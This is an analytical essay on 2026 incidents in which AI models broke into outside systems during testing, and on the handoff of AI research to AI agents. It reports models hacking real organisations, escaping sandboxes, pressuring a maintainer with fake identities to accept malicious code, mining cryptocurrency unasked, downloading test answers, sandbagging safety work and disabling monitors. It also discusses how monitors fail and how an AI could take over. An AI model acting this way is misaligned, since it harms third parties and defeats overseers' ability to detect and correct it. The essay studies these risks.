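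An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. In July Anthropic found this encouraging because the model was the newest of the three Anthropic had identified by then. By September Anthropic had repeatedly replayed the moment when the model reached this conclusion, and the model stopped in only about one replay in 18.

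In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible, and tried to abandon the test. A fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a machine belonging to an outside organisation.

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgement about five weeks later, in September, and identified two kinds of misalignment, recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic conceded that it should not have drawn strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them. Although Anthropic had looked harder than most companies, its first account was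 too lenient towards its own models. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Simple weaknesses and a follower's model

These break-ins required only simple weaknesses, such as weak passwords and services that did not ask for one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a website that lacked several common protections, so most frontier models could easily exploit it. Any model above a modest level of capability could probably have done the same. Opus 4.7 found user accounts on the site it attacked that other AI agents had apparently created earlier.

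Meta's model was also able to break into an outside system. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had promoted as its most capable model for practical coding and for work as an agent. Meta was behind in this field, and launched its first coding agent the same week to compete with products that OpenAI and Anthropic were already selling. The launch date is only a rough sign of how far behind Meta was, but the gap matters little if the break-in was easy. The January incident also suggests that a break-in doesn't require one of the best models, because the model involved was half a year older than the best of July.

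Irregular told Reuters that the Meta case came from the same fault in its test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed, and that no model escaped a sandbox. This is a fair description of what went wrong at Irregular. Axios corrected its story, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, to make clear that the Claude models had not escaped. Irregular also traces the shared problem to a single test scenario, which fits the fact that several companies' models attacked the same website. But a single scenario can't explain all the incidents, because Anthropic's first three arose in three different scenarios.

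The difference between an open connection and an escape matters for the argument that the leader loses control first. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by finding previously unknown flaws, which probably took abilities that few models had in July. That case fits the argument's first premise, that the leader's systems reach dangerous capabilities before anyone else's. The breaches in Irregular's tests do not fit it, because they required only capabilities that leaders and followers already had.

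The leaders may still have been more likely to have such a breach early because they run more tests. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At a rate of one in 10,000, a developer that runs 1,000 simulations has about a 10% chance of at least one breach, and one that runs 20,000 has an 86% chance. A follower could match the leader's risk by running more tests, without improving its models.

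### The British test and the training of Mythos 5

In a test that same summer, the leading developers' models did worse than the rest. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran seven models through simulated company networks and gave them internet access so that they could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

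In the most serious case, which was also new to the institute, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within about an hour.

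The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models is too wide to be chance, but the gap between Sol and the five models that showed no misbehavior could be. If those five had misbehaved as often as Sol, there would still be a 28% chance of seeing no misbehavior in 44 runs. So the test mainly shows that one leading model misbehaved unusually often.

Anthropic thinks a training decision contributed to this. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for giving up when something legitimately blocked its way. The company suspected that these tasks made the model lazy. Its staff found the version trained without them more pleasant to use, and alignment tests showed only a small difference between the two, so Anthropic chose that version. It now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

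After the incidents Anthropic built simulations of similar situations and ran eight of its models through them.

| Claude model | Took a severely harmful action in a simulated hacking test | Tried to get out of its sandbox in simulated coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
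| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Neither column rises steadily with capability. Mythos 5.1 is the most capable model in the table and never tried to leave its sandbox, while Sonnet 4.6, an older and weaker model, tried most often. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, because another AI was steering each simulation to provoke misbehaviour. Models in the hacking test that decided their surroundings were fake were also correct. The comparison between models is more useful than the absolute figures. It suggests that what a developer rewards in training can matter as much as how capable its model is, so a developer behind the leader, with a weaker model and careless training, could have the worse problem.

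### ROME and Kimi K3

The earliest case of unauthorised behaviour may have occurred at a company behind the leader. In a paper dated December 2025, an Alibaba-linked team described training ROME, a fairly small model designed to work as an agent. By the team's account, the agent opened a connection from a training server to an outside computer and used chips meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either. The first warning came from the company's firewall, not from the researchers' training metrics. If the paper's date is right, the episode came before all the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

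The account comes from the team itself, and nobody has examined it as closely as METR and Redwood examined the records of the Hugging Face breach. It is believable because the behaviour resembles what Anthropic later saw in a small fraction of Mythos Preview's training episodes. If it is accurate, a developer well behind the leaders had an agent acting outside its limits about seven months before OpenAI's reached Hugging Face. The first premise would then hold only for dangers that require rare abilities, not for misbehaviour in general.

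A milder case involved Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that the testing firm Frontier Security had blocked most of the internet but left open a site for installing software. Kimi K3 used that site to download the answers to its test. It didn't attack anyone, but it took the same kind of shortcut that OpenAI had accidentally rewarded when training the model behind the July breach.

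### Thirteen models compared

All these cases are accidents, and they differ in too many ways to compare leaders cleanly with followers. In November 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave 13 models from eight companies the same tests in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. Ten were open models from Chinese developers, and the other three were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

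Huang and colleagues borrow an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct needs a motive, an ability and weak control all at once. They gave each model a score for each:

- misaligned motive, such as protecting itself, seeking power or flattering its user
- ability to do harm, which covers working independently, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons
- evasion of monitoring, which includes recognising a test, underperforming on purpose, deceiving people and sabotaging controls

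The team used 29 tasks to score models on ability, motive and evasion, then multiplied the three scores to get an overall score. For example, two hypothetical models that both score 0.8 for ability and 0.5 for motive would have overall scores of 0.20 and 0.08 if they scored 0.5 and 0.2 for evasion. Similarly, the study found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had comparable abilities, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to loss of control because it was better at evading monitoring.

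The team then checked the score against behaviour in 400 simulated cases. The cases covered four kinds of misbehaviour: a system changing itself beyond what its developers had authorised, undermining rival agents, hiding a second goal, and joining with other systems to get round restrictions. An older model, GPT-4.1, reviewed the record of each case. A case counted as a failure only if the tested model achieved the harmful goal and GPT-4.1 missed it.

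The overall score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, where 1 would be a perfect match, so it accounts for roughly 70% of the variation between models. For single scenarios the correlation was 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation. With only 13 models, the plausible range for the 0.84 figure is about 0.54 to 0.95. The scenarios also combine the same traits that the score measures, which makes agreement more likely. The study is therefore stronger evidence that risk varies between models of similar ability than that anyone can forecast the risk precisely.

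Huang and colleagues tested three of Alibaba's Qwen models with and without written reasoning, and found that reasoning made the models more capable but also strengthened their misaligned motives.

This weakens a simple reading of the first premise, that the most capable system is the most dangerous. If risk is the product of ability, misaligned motive and skill at evading monitoring, a follower whose model has 80% of the leader's ability and twice its misaligned motive has 1.6 times the leader's risk, provided the two evade monitoring equally well. The follower would then have the higher monthly risk in the earlier calculation of who loses control first. But all 13 models were well behind the leaders' best by the time the study appeared, so it cannot show whether some abilities appear only in the most advanced models, as the skill of taking over a hardened network did.

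### Warnings the leader did not have

OpenAI's disclosure gave other developers a reason to search their records, and Anthropic also used the published details to build a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack in any version it ran, but a model it had deliberately trained on faulty tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. Any developer can now use the leader's accident to test its own models before release, at little cost and with no outside victim.

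Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) turns the summer's lessons into rules for every outside firm that tests its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. The tester should:

- check before each test that the environment has no internet connection
- have the model try to break out first, under close human supervision
- confirm that the task has a solution
- write limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet"), since a false statement about the environment can confuse the model
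- run a live monitor that ends the test if the model leaves its scope

A follower can adopt these rules without suffering an incident of its own, but their effect is limited. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it of its limits immediately before an action, and in 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. A line in the opening instructions may therefore do little in a test that lasts hundreds of steps.

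To help a follower, the leader also has to find and publish its mistakes before the follower catches up. The January incident became public in September, at least seven months after it happened. A follower six months behind would have reached the same level of capability, and perhaps made the same mistake, before Anthropic disclosed the incident. The warning came too late for Meta because its model was in the same faulty environment as the leaders' models.

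Followers may also be unable to afford the remedies, since a smaller company could copy Anthropic's list of rules more easily than its spending. Before the summer, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month. It still missed the outside tests, where it mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

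### Who looks and who tells

On 22 July 2026 Anthropic had no such break-ins on its public record, although its models had already broken into outside systems in four incidents. The record grew over the following weeks because staff searched repeatedly, not because the models changed. A developer that never searches will have a clean record whatever its models have done.

Victims rarely correct this. Hugging Face did, but it is an AI company with good records. Irregular did not notice either. It explains that logs from a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, so the one attack on a real target is hard to pick out. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who founded a security company, was surprised at how long OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all taken to detect the behaviour. These cases show how little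 a developer would find without a deliberate search, but not that followers monitor less well, since her criticism applies equally to the leaders and the follower.

Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A company relying on this monitor would have found the two milder incidents it was tested on but missed the most serious one.

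Developers also differ in how much they disclose. The public first learned of Meta's case from Mann's article in The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which relied on unnamed sources. One of them said that the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. Meta confirmed the break-in, blamed Irregular's misconfiguration and promised a full retrospective. Its explanation was much like the one Anthropic gave in July and had to revise after studying its transcripts. When ComplexDiscovery compared the cases, Meta had not confirmed any changes to the victim's systems or published a full report. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 7 August to question how Meta contains its models and detects anomalies as they happen, and who approves tests with weaker safeguards.

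The public record therefore makes developers that search for incidents and publish them look worse than those that do neither. Suppose a leader and a follower each have ten incidents in a year. If the leader finds and discloses seven and the follower two, outsiders will think the leader's systems misbehave more than three times as often. Such a bias would make the leader seem to lose control first even if both were equally exposed. The bias can also discourage disclosure, since a company that publishes its failures draws subpoenas and letters from politicians that a silent one avoids.

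Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, joked after Meta's admission that Google's Gemini "really needs to catch up on accidentally cyberattacking other companies." Google may be absent from the list because it sealed its tests properly, or because it has not searched as many as 141,006 of them for breaches.

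## Handing AI research to AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI agents now do much of the research and much of the checking at Anthropic and OpenAI. When Anthropic searched its records for break-ins in the summer of 2026, for example, Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that the search picked out, far more than staff could have read. An AI system could take over a company's lead without leaving the company. That lead consists of the best models, the computers that run them and the research that produces the next model. If agents carry out that research, review it and choose its direction, they control the lead in practice, even though the company still owns everything.

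*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2026) divides the handoff of AI research to AI agents into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to work on and which results to act on. Handoff is complete once agents develop their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or approves any of the work. Leading companies expect to reach that point in 2027 or 2028.

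### How much of the work agents do

The published figures come from the companies themselves. Pistillo and colleagues collected most of the figures below. The earlier figures for code and for OpenAI come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and Fortune (2026).

| Company | Date in 2026 | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May | Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase |
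| Anthropic | November | Claude wrote more than 90% of that code |
| Anthropic | February | Claude led under 1% of AI research work |
| Anthropic | August | Claude led 26% of AI research work |
| Anthropic | August | About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time |
| OpenAI | Mid-August | Agents ran for 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour |
| OpenAI | November | Agents ran for 5.7 workdays per workday of human labour |

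Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the increase still implies that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher achieves, if the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree.

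eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI's measure converts the hours its agents run into eight-hour days, including the hours of helper agents that other agents start. A figure of 5.7 means about 46 hours of running time for each eight-hour day that a person works. The agents don't do the work of 5.7 people, since some of that time goes into failed attempts. But the figure rose by more than 80% in about three months.

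The 26% figure comes from a six-level scale on which Anthropic grades research work, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It counts work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Because a person can still choose the task and decide what to do with the result, the rise in this figure does not show that agents are increasingly taking over safety assessments and deployment decisions. Pistillo and colleagues interpret it that way in their summary, but they later write that people still make the consequential decisions, and they quote Anthropic's statement that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of the research the company measured.

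The rise is still very fast for six months, and an average can hide differences between lines of research. Agents might lead every task in one line while people stay closely involved in all the others, and that line could then improve the company's models with little human attention. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report such cases separately. They also want the US government to set a common standard, since each company now chooses its own measures.

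### Fifty transcripts a week

Agents produce far more work than people can read. In September, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need about 4,000 years to read the text the agents produced. Nobody had to read it, because a computer could check the proof. Most AI research can't be checked this way, so people or AI systems have to review it.

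Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful. That is one or two in every thousand it checks, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts a week, according to Anthropic's August risk report. That is one in 2,000 of those flagged and between one in a million and one in two million of the total. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's figures imply that its software passes between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 coding transcripts to people.

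At half an hour each, reading 100,000 flagged transcripts a week would take 1,250 people working full time. Anthropic instead has software filter and summarise the flags before people choose what to read. If 20 transcripts in a given week belonged to one serious plot and the software flagged half of them, people picking 50 flagged transcripts at random would have about a 0.5% chance of reading even one of the ten. Because the choice isn't random, the real chance may be much higher, but only if AI has put the right transcripts near the top. Anthropic did not extensively test its summarising and human review steps.

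Pistillo and colleagues worry about a sudden surge in flags. If an incident produced 5,000 and people read 50 a week, reading them all would take 100 weeks. This backlog is not very alarming, since Anthropic already gets about 100,000 flags a week and does not try to read them all. In an emergency, staff can also stop the agents first and read later, as OpenAI's staff did in September after two and a half hours. A filter that discards the one transcript that matters is a more serious problem, because then nobody knows there is an emergency.

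A company could measure this danger by planting flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, and counting how many get past both the software and the human reviewers. American airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo Research has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in agents' records, but no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

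### The misalignment cycle

The danger that Pistillo and colleagues emphasise most is a repeating sequence they call the misalignment cycle:

1. A company gives research work to an agent that is misaligned, without knowing it.
2. The agent interferes with the training of its successor. It might corrupt the training data or the software that scores behaviour, or slow down research on misalignment.
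3. It also sabotages the tests, so the successor looks safe.
4. The company puts the successor to work on research, with too few safeguards.
5. The successor, which is more capable, does the same to the next model.

The steps differ in how much evidence supports them.

| Claim | Status | Best evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents inside companies break rules their developers set | Observed | Incidents at several companies, including the Hugging Face breach |
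| Standard tests can miss a misaligned model | Observed in an experiment | Tests did not tell released models from ones that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be misaligned |
| Agents work on the training and testing of other models | Observed | Agents write research code, generate and filter training data, and help score behaviour |
| An agent deliberately corrupts its successor's training | Inferred | No known case |
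| The successor inherits the fault and passes it on | Inferred | No known case |

Incidents have now been observed during ordinary work as well as in hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers the behaviour much less severe than the summer's break-ins.

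Pistillo and colleagues call the year's incidents the first real cases of bounded loss of control. That label fits only if one counts what the incidents could have led to, because the known damage was no worse than deviation, a less severe category.

The closest thing to evidence of sabotage is an OpenAI report, which Pistillo and colleagues cite in passing, on agents that covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. An agent that deliberately does poor safety work could leave a fault in its successor undiscovered, but this would not give the successor the agent's goals.

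A fault can also pass from one model to the next without any agent intending it. OpenAI's training rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and a company that reuses the same faulty tasks will teach the next model the same habit. The fourth premise of the opening argument therefore does not require a scheming agent. Because no agent is trying to hide this kind of fault, a careful company can catch it and fix the tasks, as OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to do.

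Deliberate sabotage would be harder to catch because it weakens the checks. Suppose staff have a 30% chance of finding a hidden fault in each new model. The fault then has a 24% chance of surviving four models in a row. If each faulty model also weakens the tests, halving the chance of detection each time, the fault's chance of surviving all four rises to 53%. Outside testers who do not rely on the company's agents could keep the chance of detection from falling.

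Anthropic writes that the rare misalignment in its current models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also thinks models could become aligned and capable enough to find better solutions than people have, or wise enough to stop development if they cannot. It is less certain about which of these will happen than about anything else in its forecast.

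### Why the leader gains most from relaxing review

The more research agents do, the stronger a company's reason to remove people from the rest. Suppose a project would take 100 days if people did everything. If agents take over 90% of the work and finish it almost instantly, the project takes ten days, all spent on the human share. Cutting that share from 10% to 5% halves the time, and cutting it to 1% brings it down to one day. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, the part of a task that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. Human review took only a small part of the time when people also wrote the code, but it takes most of the time once agents write it.

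Anthropic has reached this stage with its code, where human review has become a new bottleneck. Pistillo and colleagues quote its estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. A session that never waited would finish five times as fast. The gain for the company as a whole would be smaller, because staff run many sessions at once and agents need computing power for their experiments. Even so, METR's November assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

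The leading developer has the best agents, so it gains the most from each research step it hands over to them. Its agents work faster and fail less often, which also makes review seem less necessary. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". A company that believes this may see each week spent on review as giving up part of a lasting lead.

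Keeping human review could substantially reduce the leader's advantage. Suppose a follower is six months behind and progresses at the ordinary rate, while the leader progresses at twice that rate with human review and three times that rate without it. After a year, the leader is 18 months ahead if it keeps the review and 30 months ahead if it drops it.

In that example, the leader ends the year with a much bigger lead even if it keeps reviewing. It has the most to gain from relaxing review but doesn't need to in order to stay ahead. That changes if the follower drops its review and triples its speed while the leader stays at double speed, because the follower then catches up in six months. To do this, the follower would need agents nearly as good as the leader's. OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough for each to fear this from the other.

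A company can relax its review without deciding to. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a typical AI company. They point out that code is reviewed one change at a time, so many small changes to an agent's permissions could add up without anyone looking at the total. They also found that published safety policies name someone who can widen a model's internal use but nobody who can narrow it. They used only public documents, so a company may well have such a person without saying so. OpenAI's pauses show that somebody there could stop the work, at least in 2026.

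### Whether agents could run unnoticed

The misalignment cycle requires an agent to work against the company for some time without anyone stopping it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the best outside evidence on whether an agent could do this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored agents. METR investigated whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission.

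METR assessed whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's evidence included 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from sandboxes, gaining extra access, inventing results or covering their tracks.

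The incidents show that agents will break rules and sometimes hide it. They are weaker evidence that an agent would want to keep itself running for months. Wiblin, a podcast host, describes the finding as showing that agents can pursue "their own independent goals, like acquiring more compute", which suggests more settled aims than most of the incidents show.

According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter from Secure AI Now, the agents lacked the strategic judgement and the reliability to survive a serious investigation. A small gain in reliability matters a great deal to a hidden operation, as it does in an attack with many steps. If agents had a 99% chance of getting through each day without giving themselves away, they would have a 37% chance of lasting 100 days. At 99.9% a day, the chance would be 90%.

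METR expected robustness to increase substantially in the following months. In July, OpenAI's agents ran for 12 days before staff understood what they were doing. This partly supports METR's expectation, but those agents had no monitoring to evade. Monitors, where they run, may be easy to turn off. Pistillo and colleagues quote the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which says that Anthropic acknowledges "simple ways to disable monitoring".

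METR's findings do not show that leaders are in more danger than followers. They covered Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them. The companies could leave the project without anyone announcing it, and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and had little bearing on its main conclusions.

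### What people still decide

*When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a split between experts who expect automated research to impair human control and those who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The second view has become harder to hold since agents began leading a quarter of the research at Anthropic. But people at Anthropic and OpenAI still set the general direction, and senior staff still approve large decisions such as releasing a model.

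Globaia, summarising METR's November assessment of Anthropic, reports that AI speeds up research mainly by helping researchers, and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Anthropic also tested its models' judgement on 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Mythos Preview's idea 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025.

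Since Anthropic had chosen moments when the researchers did badly, it also tested the models on 127 moments when the researchers had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. People at their best were still clearly ahead in early 2026, even though the judge was a Claude model, which might have been expected to favour answers like its own.

Requiring human approval helps only if the person approving thinks independently. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people they advised chose it 86% of the time. The figure does not show how many would have chosen it anyway, but it is a warning about relying on human approval. Anthropic has also reported that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. This risk grows when agents propose which research to pursue, because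 it is harder to check whether a research plan is subtly steering the company in a harmful direction than whether code works.

### Whether AI can check and align AI

Replacing human reviewers with AI does not necessarily make review worse. Anthropic has Claude check proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before merging them. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website and missed the rest. People had missed all of these bugs, so an AI reviewer can catch some that human reviewers don't.

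Customer monitoring provides similar evidence. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude briefly assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. With Claude Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger automated checker rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. It has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. The method improves as the models do, so the leading developer would have the best version of it.

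However, this method looks for harmful users, while the misalignment cycle involves a harmful model. A model that wanted to hide its own behaviour would have good reason to report favourably on itself. Using a different model as the checker helps, but models that a company trains in similar ways may miss the same problems. False alarms are also a problem. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of Anthropic's internal transcripts would produce between 500,000 and a million false alarms a week, and another AI would have to sort through them.

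Automated review may also get harder as models improve. On 2 December the UK AI Security Institute published Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which tracks the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable. Many of these are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Better reviewers can offset this only if they improve faster than agents become harder to monitor.

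A more hopeful reply is that agents can speed up the research that keeps them under control. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may soon be the weak supervisors. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, designing every experiment themselves and using about $18,000 of computing power.

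That result is impressive and addresses a real alignment problem, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Agents do best when their success can be scored. No such score exists for the hardest question in alignment, which is whether a capable model has hidden goals. Kapoor and colleagues' gap between checkable and open-ended tasks therefore matters more for alignment than for making models more capable, because a company can measure capability gains quite directly. Even if agents speed up both kinds of research, alignment could fall further behind.

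Using AI agents for alignment research is also circular, because the agents may themselves be misaligned. A company can reduce this problem by giving the work to older, weaker models that it trusts more, or by having several different models check each other's results. Both measures slow the research, so the choice is again hardest for a leader that fears losing its place.

### What a system would still need

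A misaligned system that ran most of a company's research would still need a lasting goal before it could dominate anything. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in July, but mainly to pass their tests. If a system held a lead for months, its many copies would have to share one goal, and its successors would have to keep that goal after further training. Giving a successor particular goals is an alignment problem that nobody has solved for models this capable. The system would have to be better at alignment than its developers, as Agent-4 is in *AI 2027*.

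An escaped system would also need computing power. Pistillo and colleagues cite an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown to argue that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than AI companies do now. An escaped system running on a few stolen servers would likewise soon fall behind the models its former developer went on to build. A system that wanted to keep the lead would do better to stay in the company's data centres and remain useful, but people there could switch it off, so it would have to keep their trust until they no longer could.

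A system that controlled one company would also have to overcome rivals and governments. OpenAI and Anthropic are both handing research over to AI agents, so it would face the other company's systems at a similar level. Anthropic imagines a world in which a self-improving model becomes dominant as its abilities surpass those of people and it spreads through the wider economy. For that to happen, businesses and officials would have to adopt it, which takes longer than changing how one laboratory works. Anthropic also points out that greater intelligence cannot make elections come sooner or reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

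The system would need the authority within the company to start large training runs and put new models to work, or reliable influence over the people who have that authority. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. It was considering a rule that people must review and approve certain decisions but had not said which ones.
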